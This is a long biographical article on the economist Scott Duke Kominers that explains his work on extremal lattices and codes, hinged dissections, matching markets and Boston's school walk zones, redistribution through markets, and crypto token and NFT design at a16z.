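# Scott Duke Kominers: a career in market design, crypto and AI

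## Mathematics and economics at Harvard, 2005–2011

Scott Duke Kominers is an economist and mathematician at Harvard Business School who works on market design, the branch of economics that designs the rules of markets and allocation systems, such as auctions or school admissions. Since 2022 he has also been a research partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, in its crypto investment arm, which was called a16z crypto until October 2026. He has worked with AI systems and written about them since 2017, as an economist whose work is predicting what people will do under a given set of rules.

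Kominers took up mathematics before economics. In 2005, as a student at Walt Whitman High School in Bethesda, Maryland, he reached the semifinals of the Intel Science Talent Search, a national research competition for high-school seniors. Science Service's *Intel Science Talent Search* booklet lists him among 300 semifinalists from 1,600 entrants. He is not among the 40 finalists listed in Society for Science's *Intel Science Talent Search – 2005*. He is also an alumnus of the Research Science Institute, a summer research programme for high-school students, and of the 2005 International Science and Engineering Fair.

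The project was titled "On Universality Properties of Positive-Definite Integral Quadratic Forms". A quadratic form is an expression such as x² + y² + z², in which every term has degree two. It is universal if it can equal every positive whole number when its variables are whole numbers. The sum of three squares is not universal, since no three squares add up to 7, but the sum of four squares is, as Lagrange proved in 1770. According to ITSPmagazine's notes for a podcast interview with Kominers, his love of mathematics began with this project.

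Kominers studied mathematics at Harvard College, with a minor in ethnomusicology, and graduated summa cum laude in 2009, according to the biography on his website. He had published several papers by then.

### Lattices and codes with Noam Elkies

Much of Kominers's undergraduate work concerned lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points that contains the origin, and in which the sum or difference of any two points is also in the grid. The corners of the squares on graph paper form a two-dimensional lattice. Kominers worked with lattices in 56, 72 and 96 dimensions, and the number of dimensions is called the lattice's rank. Even in these dimensions, one can compute the norm of each point, which is its squared distance from the origin.

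These lattices are even and unimodular, or "Type II", which means that every norm is an even whole number, the inner product of any two points is a whole number, and the lattice has exactly one point per unit of volume. They exist only in ranks divisible by 8. In 1975 Mallows, Odlyzko and Sloane limited how far apart the closest points can be by proving that the smallest nonzero norm in rank n is at most 2⌊n/24⌋ + 2, where the brackets mean rounding down. For rank 72 the limit is 8. A lattice that reaches the limit is called extremal. The best-known example is the Leech lattice, the only extremal lattice of rank 24.

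Kominers asked whether the shortest vectors of an extremal lattice generate it, meaning that one can reach every point from the origin using only the shortest possible steps. Many ordinary lattices fail this test. For example, in a grid whose points are one unit apart along each row and whose rows are two units apart, the shortest steps never leave the row. Boris Venkov and Michio Ozeki had shown that the shortest vectors do generate extremal lattices of rank 32, and Ozeki had shown the same for rank 48. Kominers (2007) extended the result to ranks 56, 72 and 96 in *Configurations of Extremal Even Unimodular Lattices*. The Harvard mathematician Noam Elkies directed the research, and a 2006 fellowship from PRISE, Harvard's summer programme for undergraduate researchers, helped fund it.

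The proof for rank 72 is a counting argument. Suppose some lattice point is not a sum of shortest vectors, which have norm 8. Let x₀ be the point nearest the origin among those that differ from it by a sum of shortest vectors. The norm of x₀ must be at least 10. Its inner product with any shortest vector is at most 4 in absolute value, because if it were 5 or more, adding or subtracting that vector would give a point nearer the origin. So each of the 6,218,175,600 shortest vectors has an inner product with x₀ of 0, ±1, ±2, ±3 or ±4. Each positive value occurs as often as its negative, which leaves five unknown counts.

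Those vectors are also spread so evenly around their sphere that, for any polynomial of degree up to 11, the average over the vectors equals the average over the whole sphere. This property is called a "spherical 11-design". Together with the total number of vectors, it gives six equations for the five unknowns. Such a system usually has no solution, and this one can have a solution only if a certain determinant is zero. Kominers computed the determinant as a polynomial in the norm of x₀ and found that it is not zero for any positive norm, so the unreachable point does not exist.

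When he proved this, nobody knew whether extremal lattices of rank 72 or 96 existed, so for those ranks the theorem might have described lattices that don't exist. Gabriele Nebe constructed one of rank 72 in a 2012 paper. The existence of one of rank 96 is still an open question, and *On the degree-2 Siegel theta series of extremal even unimodular lattices* (Kominers, 2026) states its rank-96 results as conditional on existence. The largest rank with a known example was 80 until September 2026, when *Two Extremal Even Unimodular Lattices of Rank 88* (2026) gave a construction for rank 88.

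Ozeki had found extremal lattices of rank 40 that their shortest vectors do not generate, and had shown that the shortest and next-shortest vectors together generate every extremal lattice of that rank. Kominers and a fellow student, Zachary Abel, extended the second result to ranks 80 and 120. Elkies and Kominers then showed in *Refined Configuration Results for Extremal Type II Lattices* (2009) that in ranks 40 and 80 the next-shortest vectors generate the lattice on their own. They assumed the opposite and again counted inner products. For rank 40, the equations forced three of the counts into the proportions 4688 to 4293 to −37, which is impossible because a count of vectors cannot be negative.

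Kominers returned to the question in *Extremal Type II lattices of rank 72* (2026), proving that the next-shortest vectors generate those lattices too. This time the equations fix every count exactly. For each shortest vector x₀ there are 2,595,532,800 next-shortest vectors y, of norm 10, whose inner product with x₀ is 4. Subtracting x₀ from such a y leaves a vector of norm 10 − 8 + 8 = 10, so x₀ is the difference of two next-shortest vectors. One such y is enough, because the 2007 theorem covers everything else. Kominers used large language models to help with the computations, and writes that the problem, the methods and the final text are his own.

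Elkies and Kominers also asked the same question about codes. A binary linear code is a set of strings of 0s and 1s, all of the same length, in which adding any two strings digit by digit without carrying gives another string in the set. Engineers use such codes to detect and correct transmission errors. The number of 1s in a string is its weight, which corresponds to the norm in a lattice, and a Type II code is a self-dual code in which every weight is divisible by 4. The smallest has length 8 and sixteen strings: one of all 0s, one of all 1s, and fourteen with exactly four 1s. The strings with four 1s generate the rest, because 11110000 plus 00001111 gives the string of all 1s. In *Configurations of Extremal Type II Codes* (2015), Elkies and Kominers proved that the lightest nonzero strings generate every extremal Type II code of length 8, 24, 32, 48, 56, 72 or 96.

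*Weighted Generating Functions for Type II Lattices and Codes* (Elkies and Kominers, 2011), which includes part of Kominers's undergraduate thesis, gives a method for modeling arguments about codes on arguments about lattices. Mathematicians had long studied lattices with weighted theta functions, which record both how many points of each norm there are and how evenly they are spread. An equivalent for codes existed, but few people used it, and the known proofs relied on intricate combinatorial sums that did not resemble the lattice theory. Elkies and Kominers rebuilt the theory for codes on the same algebra as the lattice version.

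The collaboration continued after Kominers finished his degree. In *Scott Kominers*, a profile for Harvard's undergraduate Lowell House, he counts Elkies among his mentors and role models since college and calls himself "a huge proponent of undergraduate research".

### Hinged dissections and the Morgan Prize

Another undergraduate result concerns hinged dissections. Mathematicians have known since 1814 that any polygon can be cut into finitely many pieces and rearranged into any other polygon of equal area. In a hinged dissection, the pieces must also stay joined at their corners as they swing from one shape into the other. The first published example dates from 1864, and the puzzle-maker Henry Dudeney published the famous one in 1902, in which four hinged pieces fold from a square into an equilateral triangle. O'Rourke devoted *Computational Geometry Column 44* to the open problem of whether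 every pair of polygons of equal area has a hinged dissection.

*Hinged Dissections Exist* (Abbott, Abel and colleagues, 2007) proved that any two polygons of equal area can be formed from the same set of hinged pieces. Kominers wrote it with five others, including Abel and the MIT geometers Erik and Martin Demaine. They start with an ordinary dissection without hinges and hinge the pieces together arbitrarily, which usually leaves the hinges in the wrong places for the second shape. To fix this, they cut chains of thin triangles out of the pieces. In one position the chains fill the gaps they came from, and in another they let part of the figure hang from a different corner, which has the effect of moving the hinge. Repeating this step gets every piece to where it has to go, but it greatly increases the number of pieces.

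A single chain of pieces can fold into every polygon in any finite list of polygons of equal area. A further construction keeps the pieces from passing through one another as they move, which earlier theory had allowed. The method also works for solid shapes when an ordinary dissection exists, which is not always the case in three dimensions. The paper suggests uses in reconfigurable robots and nanomanufacturing, but it proves only that such chains exist, and they require many pieces.

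On 14 January 2010, at the Joint Mathematics Meetings in San Francisco, Kominers received the Frank and Brennie Morgan Prize, which three American mathematical societies give each year for outstanding undergraduate research in mathematics. Under the rules in *About this Prize*, the work may span several papers and need not be published, but the student must finish it before graduating. Harvard Gazette's *Scott Duke Kominers receives 2010 AMS-MAA-SIAM Morgan Prize* (2010) quotes the citation, which honours an "outstanding and prolific record of undergraduate research" in number theory, computational geometry and mathematical economics. The article highlights his work on lattices and hinged dissections, and also mentions published puzzles, haikus and musicology papers. The American Mathematical Society's *2010 Prizes and Awards* lists one honorable mention for the Morgan Prize, Maria Monks.

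### Alvin Roth and market design

So the prize-winning work already involved economics. According to ITSPmagazine's notes, which give only an outline, the school project drew Kominers into mathematics, which later led him to a deep interest in economics. He stayed at Harvard for graduate study in Business Economics, took a master's degree in 2010 and finished the doctorate in spring 2011, two years after his bachelor's degree. His dissertation was "Matching Models of Markets", and the Mathematics Genealogy Project lists Alvin Roth as his adviser.

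Roth had made a similar move a generation earlier. His doctorate was in operations research, a branch of applied mathematics, and a game theory class at Stanford drew him towards economics. According to Harvard Magazine's *Alvin Roth* (2008), he passed up jobs in mathematics departments for a joint post in economics and business at the University of Illinois, and came to Harvard in 1998. He looked for markets that had failed, because a failure shows how a market works and sometimes how to repair it. He told Live Science that he studied the "rules of the game" by which markets run. Market designers build and repair these rules, which much of economics takes as given.

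Roth's best-known repairs are in matching markets, where price alone does not decide who gets what because each side must also choose the other. A hospital, for example, does not hire whichever young doctor will work for the least, and a doctor cannot buy a post. In 1962 the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published a procedure for pairing the two sides of such a market, and Roth applied the idea to matching American medical students with hospitals. He and Shapley shared the Nobel prize in economics for this line of work in October 2012 (Sharon, 2012, *Making a Shidduch*).

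Gale and Shapley wanted a stable matching, meaning an assignment in which no two parties would both rather be matched with each other than keep what they have. If such a pair exists, the two have a reason to make their own arrangement outside the system, and a system with many such pairs tends to fail. Their procedure, deferred acceptance, always finds a stable matching. Each student applies to the school at the top of their list. Each school provisionally holds the applicants it ranks highest, up to its number of seats, and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to the next school on their lists, and each school compares the new applicants with those it is holding, on equal terms. When there are no more rejections, the provisional places become final.

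In this example, three students apply to three schools with one seat each. Students A and B both rank the schools X, Y, Z. Student C ranks them Y, X, Z. School X ranks the students B, C, A, and school Y ranks them A, C, B. School Z's ranking does not matter.

| Round | New applications | X holds | Y holds | Z holds | Turned away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B to X; C to Y | B | C | nobody | A, by X |
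| 2 | A to Y | B | A | nobody | C, by Y |
| 3 | C to X | B | A | nobody | C, by X |
| 4 | C to Z | B | A | C | nobody |

The result is A at Y, B at X and C at Z. This matching is stable because no student and school would both prefer each other to their current matches. B already has their first choice. A would rather be at X, but X ranks B above A. C would rather be at X or Y, but X ranks B above C and Y ranks A above C.

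The same reasoning works for any number of students and schools. If a student ends up preferring another school, the student must have applied there and been refused in favor of someone the school liked more. After that, the school replaced students only with ones it liked more, so it would not want to switch either. The procedure must also stop, since no student applies to the same school twice.

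Deferring the schools' final decisions keeps the matching stable and makes it safe for students to rank schools honestly. If first-round decisions were final, X would keep B and Y would keep C. A would apply to Y in the second round, find the seat taken and end up at Z. The matching would be unstable, because A and Y would prefer each other to their assigned matches. A would also have been worse off for being honest, since ranking Y first would have got A in. Roth proved in 1982 that under deferred acceptance, when the students do the applying, no student can gain by misstating their preferences. In a school district, this means parents can list the schools in the order they actually like them.

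## Research and faculty posts in market design, from 2011

From 2011 to 2013 Kominers held a research post at the Becker Friedman Institute, an economics research centre at the University of Chicago. On his website he gives his title there as inaugural Saieh Family Fellow in Economics, while the institute gives it as inaugural Research Scholar. He then returned to Harvard, where he was a Junior Fellow of the Society of Fellows from 2013 to 2017. The society pays a few early-career scholars, usually for three years, to research whatever they like, with no courses to teach. In spring 2016 he was also a visiting fellow at the Oxford Martin School.

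By August 2017 he was an associate professor at Harvard Business School, where he is now the Sarofim-Rock Professor of Business Administration. He is also an affiliate of Harvard's economics department and of its Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications. According to the acknowledgements in his papers, two of the center's funds supported the work on school choice and inequality described below. He is an editor of *The Review of Economics and Statistics* and sits on the board of editors of the *Journal of Economic Literature*. From 2019 to 2023 he was vice-chair of SIGecom, an association for researchers in economics and computation.

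The biography from a16z crypto lists three honours from these years. Kominers became a Kavli Frontiers of Science Fellow in 2015, a title for young scientists who take part in symposia of the US National Academy of Sciences. In 2016 he won Harvard's Star Family Prize for Excellence in Advising, which is given for advising undergraduates. In 2018 he won a Webby Award, a prize for online work, though the biography does not name the work.

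Most of his papers have co-authors. His publication list on RePEc, a database of economics research, includes work with Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy of the University of Chicago on mobility between generations, with Lauren Cohen and Umit Gurun on patent trolls, and with David Delacrétaz and Alexander Teytelboym on resettling refugees. His longest-running collaborations are in matching theory.

### Contracts and trading networks

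In the school example above, a match consists only of a student and a school. A hospital and a nurse must also agree on terms such as pay and hours. In matching theory, a contract is a possible deal that names the two parties and states its terms. The same nurse and hospital might have one possible contract for day shifts and another, at higher pay, for nights. John William Hatfield and Paul Milgrom set out the theory for two-sided markets in 2005, and Hatfield became one of Kominers's most frequent co-authors. In this theory, an outcome is a set of contracts. It is stable if nobody wants to drop a contract they have signed and no group would rather sign new ones among themselves.

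Deferred acceptance still finds a stable outcome if preferences satisfy the substitutes condition. Under this condition, a party that rejects an offer would still reject it if more offers were added. The stability argument in the school example relied on this, since a school never wanted back a student it had rejected.

The argument fails when someone wants two things together. Suppose a restaurant wants to hire both a cook and a waiter, or neither. A café has one job and would rather give it to the cook than to the waiter. The cook prefers the restaurant, and the waiter prefers the café. If the restaurant hires both, the waiter leaves for the café. The restaurant has no use for a cook alone, so it lets the cook go. The café then replaces the waiter with the cook. Now the waiter is out of work and the cook would rather be at the restaurant, so the restaurant can hire them both again. No arrangement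 is stable. The restaurant violates the substitutes condition because it turns down the cook alone but wants the cook when the waiter is also available.

Hatfield and Kominers (2012), in *Matching in Networks with Bilateral Contracts*, extended the theory to networks of firms that buy from some firms and sell to others. The condition now requires a firm to treat its possible purchases as substitutes for one another, and its possible sales likewise. It also requires that a new chance to sell never makes the firm buy less, and that a new chance to buy never makes it sell less. If the network is a supply chain, where no firm's output comes back to it through other firms, this condition guarantees a stable outcome, and no broader class of preferences does.

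Outside supply chains, even firms that satisfy the condition may have no stable outcome. Imagine a steelmaker that needs machine tools to produce a batch of steel, and a toolmaker that needs that batch to produce the tools. Both gain from trading with each other. But a shipyard also wants the steel, and the steelmaker would rather sell to it. If the steelmaker does, the toolmaker gets no steel and supplies no tools, which leaves the steelmaker with nothing to sell. With no trade, the steelmaker and the toolmaker would again gain from dealing with each other.

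Flexible prices solve this problem. In *Stability and Competitive Equilibrium in Trading Networks* (2013), Hatfield, Kominers, Alexandru Nichifor, Michael Ostrovsky and Alexander Westkamp allowed firms to attach any payment to a trade, and assumed that an extra dollar is worth the same to a firm however many it has. The two-part condition, which they call full substitutability, then guarantees a stable outcome in any network, with or without loops. In the steel example, the toolmaker can offer more for the steel than the shipyard is willing to pay, and raise the price of its tools by the same amount. Neither the toolmaker nor its steel supplier loses, and the shipyard drops out. The stable outcomes are also efficient, and essentially the same as the competitive equilibria, in which firms take prices as given and supply equals demand.

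For markets that do not allow such payments, Fleiner, Janko and colleagues (2015) proposed a weaker requirement called trail stability in *Trading networks with bilateral contracts*. Under full substitutability, at least one outcome always meets it. They also proved that checking whether an outcome is stable against every group of firms is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for all large networks. They presented this work at AMMA, a market design conference that Kominers co-chaired in 2015.

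### Boston's walk zones

In an EAI interview before that conference, titled *There are many new areas of market design worth exploring*, Kominers said that one of the field's greatest challenges was "about translation", meaning teaching policymakers and entrepreneurs what market designers know. He had already worked on a case in Boston where a detail of the school assignment system had kept the policy from working for more than a decade without anyone noticing.

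In 1999 Boston stopped using race to assign school places. Some residents wanted a return to neighbourhood schools, and others wanted families to keep a choice of schools across a wide area. The School Committee compromised by giving children in a school's walk zone priority for half of its seats and opening the other half to everyone on equal terms. The walk zone for elementary schools had a radius of one mile, and a lottery broke ties. Walk-zone children's share of places at popular schools stayed at around 50 per cent, although priority for half the seats and a fair chance at the rest should have given them well over half.

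Umut Dur, Kominers, Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez explained why in *Reserve Design* (2018). They reran the assignment under different rules, using the school rankings that families had submitted from 2009 to 2012 and the original lottery numbers. They could reuse the rankings because families have no reason to misstate their preferences under deferred acceptance, whichever of these rules applies. For the youngest children, in grade K1, abolishing the walk-zone priority would have changed only 3 per cent of 8,333 assignments, so the compromise was almost the same as having no priority at all. Extending the priority to every seat would have changed 19 per cent.

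The cause was the precedence order, the order in which a school fills its reserved and open seats. Boston filled the reserved seats first. Suppose a school has 100 seats, 50 of them reserved for neighbours. It gets 100 applicants from the neighbourhood and 100 from elsewhere, and the lottery spreads both groups evenly, so the best 100 numbers belong to 50 neighbours and 50 others.

If the school fills the reserved seats first, they go to the 50 neighbours with the best lottery numbers. The remaining neighbours all have numbers in the bottom half, so they lose every open seat to the 50 outsiders with numbers in the top half. If the school fills the open seats first, they go to the people with the best 50 numbers, who are 25 neighbours and 25 outsiders. The reserved seats then go to 50 of the remaining 75 neighbours.

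| Rule | Neighbours in open seats | Neighbours in reserved seats | Neighbours admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reserved seats | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 50 reserved seats, filled first | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 reserved seats, filled last | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| All 100 seats reserved | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Filling the open seats first therefore gives a result halfway between no reserve and a full reserve, roughly what people expected from a half-and-half compromise.

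The Boston data showed the same pattern. With no reserve, 46.2 per cent of K1 applicants would have got a place at a school in their walk zone, and with every seat reserved, 57.4 per cent. With half the seats reserved, the figure was 46.6 per cent if the reserved seats were filled first and 54.8 per cent if the open seats were. Filling the open seats first would therefore have given 691 more children a walk-zone place, about three-quarters of the difference between no reserve and a full one. Boston's actual system, which had some further details, gave 47.2 per cent. Dur and colleagues calculated that a reserve of only 5 to 10 per cent would have had about the same effect if the open seats had been filled first.

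Bad lottery numbers were only part of the neighbours' difficulty. In the paper's simulation of a separate lottery for the open seats, the K1 figure rose only to 48.4 per cent. Many neighbours already had reserved seats by then, so outsiders still outnumbered the remaining neighbours. Separate lotteries also tended to leave more children without any place.

Kominers and his co-authors proved that at any one school, reserving another seat or moving a reserved seat later in the order never reduces the number of neighbours admitted. This holds under deferred acceptance, even though a change at one school can set off a long series of moves as rejected students apply to others. Across a whole city, however, the number of children at schools where they have priority can fall. In one example with three schools and seven students, reserving an extra seat cuts it from four to three. The example depends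 on carefully arranged preferences, and the Boston data showed nothing like it.

Indian courts had faced the same issue decades earlier. Indian engineering colleges reserve seats for disadvantaged castes. An applicant from one of these groups who qualifies without the reserve takes an ordinary seat, which leaves the reserved seats for others. In a 1970s Supreme Court case, a judge warned that the better-off members of these groups could otherwise take all the benefit.

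The findings reached Boston during a year-long public debate over school assignment that included more than 70 meetings. Advocates of neighbourhood schools were upset to learn that the reserve had done almost nothing. Supporters of wider choice wanted either to keep the existing order or to drop the reserve. In *Minimalist Market Design*, Sönmez (2024) recalls that he and Pathak told the School Committee that the system broke the 1999 policy and misled the public. In March 2013 Superintendent Carol Johnson recommended ending walk-zone priority rather than switching the order, and the committee agreed. The new system still favoured short journeys, because it gave each family its own menu of schools, mostly near home. Boston kept deferred acceptance, as Pathak and Shi (2014) describe in *Demand Modeling, Forecasting, and Counterfactuals, Part I*.

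The research corrected a misunderstanding, and the city then chose a different policy. Pathak, Rees-Jones and Sönmez (2020), in *Reversing Reserves*, asked 1,013 people to choose between reserve systems and found widespread confusion, which can lead people to support rules that work against their own interests. Researchers are also still working out the effects of precedence when one child qualifies for several kinds of reserved seat. *Overlapping Reserves without a Common Priority* (2026), which applies its theory to Chile, proves that with two reserves, filling one first never reduces access for students who qualify only for the other. As in Boston, this is because the first reserve absorbs students who qualify for both.

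### Redistribution through markets

Kominers has also worked with Piotr Dworczak of Northwestern University and Mohammad Akbarpour of Stanford on how a market can favour poor people when nobody knows exactly who they are. Their collaboration began at the Becker Friedman Institute.

Economists usually recommend the market-clearing price, at which the number of people who want to buy equals the number who want to sell. It produces the largest total gain from trade, measured in money. But a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Poor sellers accept low prices because they need the cash, which pushes the market price down, while a designer who cares about inequality would like them to receive more. In *Redistribution Through Markets* (2021), Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour worked out the best rules for such a designer.

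A May 2018 draft by Dworczak and colleagues illustrates the trade-off with an example in which there are as many buyers as sellers. Each seller has one unit of a good, each buyer wants one, and people's values for it are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A buyer gains the value of the good minus the price. Money is worth three times as much to sellers as to buyers, so a seller gains three times the price, minus the value of the good. The market clears at a price of 1/4, where three-quarters of each side trade.

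| Policy | Buyers pay | Sellers receive | Share who trade | Average gain, buyers | Average gain, sellers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-clearing price | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Price floor | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Price gap and payment to all sellers | 1/2 | 1/6, plus 1/6 whether or not they sell | 1/2 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

At a floor of 1/2, every seller wants to sell but only half can, so a lottery decides who does. Sellers still gain more than buyers lose. The third policy works better because it needs no lottery. The sellers who value the good least are the ones who trade, and the gap between the two prices funds an equal lump sum for every seller. This result holds generally when buyers and sellers differ in wealth but people on the same side are fairly similar. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary suggests that a rideshare company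 could use the gap between what riders pay and what drivers receive to fund insurance for all drivers.

When sellers include both rich and poor, a higher price targets need better than a lump sum paid to everyone, because it reaches only those willing to sell, who tend to be the ones who need money. In Northwestern University's *When inequality is significant, free markets are not necessarily the way* (2020), Kominers gives the example of people who drove for rideshare and delivery companies early in the pandemic. Taking that risk for a little extra income was, he says, "a signal of need". Paying them more than the market wage means rationing the work, because more people want it than can have it.

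Rationing is wasteful, so it can be worthwhile only when inequality is large enough that the poorest sellers value money more than twice as much as the average seller. Dworczak and colleagues explain this threshold in the published supplement. If the designer raises a low price slightly and keeps the number of sales the same, more people want to sell, so each has a smaller chance of doing so. For a seller who would have given the good away, the higher price and the lower chance cancel out exactly. A seller who was only just willing to sell at the old price gains almost the full increase. On average, sellers gain about half of what the designer spends. The designer could have spent the same money on a lump sum for all sellers, so rationing can be better only if the poorest sellers' need for money exceeds the threshold. Even then, it is best only when few people trade and the budget is not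 too tight.

The September 2018 draft also included the result that rationing buyers is never optimal when lump sums are possible, because the poorest potential buyers do not buy. The published version is less absolute, and its supplement extends the factor-of-two reasoning to buyers. In *Inequality and Market Design* (2024), Dworczak describes how rationing buyers can work. The designer offers the good for certain at a high price, or at a low price with some chance of missing out. Those willing to pay most choose certainty, so the designer can direct a discount to the others. If willingness to pay depends mostly on taste rather than wealth, rationing no longer serves its purpose.

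These results assume a large market for a single indivisible good, where participation is voluntary and the market has to pay for itself. The designer cannot see how much any individual needs money, but knows how need relates to willingness to trade across the population. That is a demanding assumption, because people's choices in the market depend only on how they value the good relative to money, so a rich person who barely wants something can behave just like a poor person who wants it badly. Dworczak lists the case where the designer lacks this knowledge as an open problem. Lump-sum payments are also a problem if people can join the market just to collect them. Where that rules them out, price controls can be the best remaining tool even if everyone on the same side of the market is equally poor.

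Many economists would object that price controls prevent trades that would benefit both sides, and that a government that wants to help the poor should give them money and leave prices alone. The second welfare theorem, a standard result in economics, supports this view, since it implies that a government can reach any efficient outcome by first redistributing wealth and then letting markets work. Dworczak replies that the theorem does not hold when the government cannot observe who should receive the money. In the September 2018 draft, Dworczak and colleagues say they do not consider markets a better tool for redistribution than income tax. Their argument is for regulators, such as a city housing authority, who control one market but not the tax system. Kominers also acknowledges that a higher wage has a downside for the drivers themselves, because it makes rides more expensive and leaves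 fewer hours of work.

That reply leaves open whether a government that does control income tax should ever interfere with prices. A 1976 theorem by Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz suggests that it should not if people differ only in their ability to earn. *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design* (2025), which Kominers wrote with co-authors including Doligalski, Dworczak and Akbarpour, allows people to differ in their tastes as well. They found that income tax alone is still enough under three conditions: tastes do not change how much an extra dollar is worth to someone, do not affect how much the government cares about that person, and are unrelated to earning ability. If any of these conditions fails, intervening in markets can help.

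They use health care as an example. If people differed only in earning ability, high spending on health care would be a sign of high income, and taxing income would be the better response. But some people spend more because they are ill. A poor person with a serious illness may have little left for anything else, which makes an extra dollar especially valuable. An income tax treats that person the same as a healthy one with the same earnings, while a subsidy for basic care gives more help to the one who is ill. The detailed policies in the paper come from a much simplified economy with only two levels of earning ability, one of them zero, so they support the principle better than they support any particular subsidy.

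## Crypto research at a16z, from 2021

Kominers began publishing on crypto in 2021. In April he co-wrote "Bitcoin and Beyond", a commentary on the beliefs behind cryptocurrencies, according to his Project Syndicate author page. That autumn he wrote two essays with Jad Esber, a co-founder of the startup Koodos, for *Future*, the online magazine of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). According to the disclosures under the essays, he was already advising Novi and Diem, the digital-wallet and digital-currency projects that Facebook started, as well as the question-and-answer site Quora.

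Crypto gives a market designer unusual freedom. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep, so that no single party can change its records. Some blockchains also run programs, which a developer can make impossible to alter later. Such a program commits everyone to its rules in advance, whereas Boston's School Committee could change its assignment rules with a vote. Anyone who creates a token, a unit on a blockchain that people can own and transfer, therefore has to write the rules of a small economy before it opens.

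### Points and coins

In *A Novel Framework for Reputation-Based Systems*, from September 2021, Esber and Kominers ask how an online platform should reward its contributors. Many crypto projects gave contributors tokens meant both to show their standing and to pay them. Esber and Kominers argue that one token cannot do both. Suppose a charity gives a token to everyone who completes 500 hours of community service. If holders can sell it, nobody can tell whether a holder did the work or bought the token. Once people stop trusting it as a sign of service, fewer of them want to buy it, so it also becomes worse as payment.

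Their solution uses two tokens. Users earn "points" for good contributions and can never transfer them. At intervals the platform pays a dividend of "coins" to everyone who holds points, and users can sell the coins. Buying or selling coins doesn't change a user's reputation.

The platform then has to choose how to divide each dividend. Suppose one user has 1 point, another has 3, and there are 100 coins to share. If every point earns the same, they get 25 and 75. To keep its most committed users, the platform can make each extra point worth more than the last. If shares depend on the square of a user's points, the split is 10 and 90. To attract newcomers, it can make each extra point worth less, and using square roots gives about 37 and 63. Esber and Kominers warn that a rule like this is hard to maintain when users are anonymous. The second user could have earned the 3 points through three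 separate accounts and collected 75 coins instead of 63.

The size of the dividend depends on the supply of coins. If the total is capped, dividends have to shrink over time unless users spend coins back into the system. If each coin is a claim on the platform's treasury, the supply can grow as the treasury does. Regular dividends suit platforms where people work steadily and need a stable income, while irregular ones suit occasional projects.

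Ideally, a user's reward for earning one more point equals the value to the platform of the work that earned it. Points should also lose value over time. Otherwise the earliest users, who may only have heard about the project first, would keep collecting a large share of the coins without contributing anything new.

One weakness of the system is that a user who cannot transfer points may still be able to sell the whole account. Esber and Kominers also caution that rewards cannot make up for a product people don't otherwise want, and that a game designed mainly for earning money will attract speculators. Axie Infinity, one of the games they mention as experimenting in this area, later collapsed.

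The second essay, *Decentralized Identity*, followed in November. It describes how people could carry their reputations between websites in a crypto wallet, which would hold a public, dated record of what they have made, earned and bought. A designer's wallet could serve as a verified portfolio, and a borrower's as a credit history that works in any country. Esber and Kominers acknowledge serious problems. A bare list of transactions lacks context, wallets are not secure enough, and crypto users at the time were disproportionately rich, white and male, so the system could widen existing gaps. A permanent record can also mean that people never escape a mistake, which is in tension with the first essay's view that reputation should fade.

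### The research group

In April 2022 a16z crypto set up a research group headed by Tim Roughgarden, a Columbia computer scientist who studies the incentives in computer systems. He had published the first formal analysis of a disputed change to how Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, charges its users, and his analysis helped persuade them to accept the change. Dan Boneh, a Stanford cryptographer, became senior research adviser.

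a16z crypto's founding announcement now lists three founding research partners: Kominers, the cryptocurrency researcher Joseph Bonneau, and Valeria Nikolaenko, a cryptographer who had worked on Diem. The original version, which Alvin Roth copied onto his blog *Market Design*, included a fourth, Benedikt Bünz, who in the end did not join.

The research partners publish research and work with the companies a16z has invested in. With the firm's engineers and lawyers, they look for solutions to hard problems, turn them into working code and check that the result is legal. According to his a16z biography, Kominers works on market and incentive design, game theory, token economics, platform strategy and consumer applications.

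He kept his Harvard post, and the two jobs overlap. At Harvard he teaches about marketplaces and "web3", the industry's name for internet services built on blockchains, and he is one of the lead investigators of the university's Crypto, Fintech and Web3 Lab.

### *The Everything Token*

In January 2024 Kominers and the marketer Steve Kaczynski published *The Everything Token*, a guide to NFTs for businesses. An NFT, or non-fungible token, is a unique token that records ownership of a particular item or membership. The best-known NFTs were digital pictures that sold for large sums in 2021 and 2022. Kominers also co-wrote a Harvard case study on one collection of these pictures, the Bored Ape Yacht Club.

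Kaczynski and Kominers argue that an NFT does more than serve as a digital receipt, because its owner is publicly identifiable and because owning it is partly a statement of loyalty to a brand. It also links the owner to everyone else who has made the same statement. They describe the holders as "a network of brand enthusiasts just waiting to be activated" (quoted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, 2024). A company can reward them or invite them to events, and they can find one another without its help. According to Blockworks' *Newsletter book review*, the book's title comes from the pair asking themselves which products NFTs could augment or replace and answering "pretty much everything".

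Marginal Revolution called the book by far the best guide to the subject and agreed that companies would adopt NFTs, but didn't expect a revolution for artists. Publishers Weekly called it an "unconvincing sales pitch" whose examples amount to "high-tech rewards programs". In one example, the frozen-pizza brand DiGiorno gives regular customers NFTs of pizza toppings, which let them try new products. The reviewer found it implausible that customers would trade the toppings, discuss them and invent characters based on them, as the authors suggest.

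A pizza company could give out samples using an ordinary customer database. Using an NFT instead would mainly let customers sell their membership and let other companies recognise it without asking the pizza company. The case for an NFT therefore depends on whether customers or other companies want either of those things, which seems unlikely for frozen pizza but more plausible for concert tickets or a collectors' club.

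### Why NFT royalties are hard to collect

Artists also liked NFTs because they might earn a royalty each time someone resold their work. According to Galaxy's *NFT Royalties*, creators on Ethereum had received more than $1.8 billion in royalties by the time traders began to push back, with 80 per cent going to 482 collections. In *How NFT royalties work*, published in June 2024, Michael Blau, Kominers and Daren Matsuoka explain that the blockchain never collected these payments automatically, though many people believed it did.

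The program behind an NFT records that the token has moved from one wallet to another, but not whether anyone paid for it, so it can't distinguish a sale from a gift or from an owner moving the token between their own wallets. Marketplaces knew the price and could pass on a royalty, but doing so was voluntary. A marketplace that skips a 5 per cent royalty leaves more money for the buyer and seller to share, so trade tends to move there, even if every other marketplace pays the royalty.

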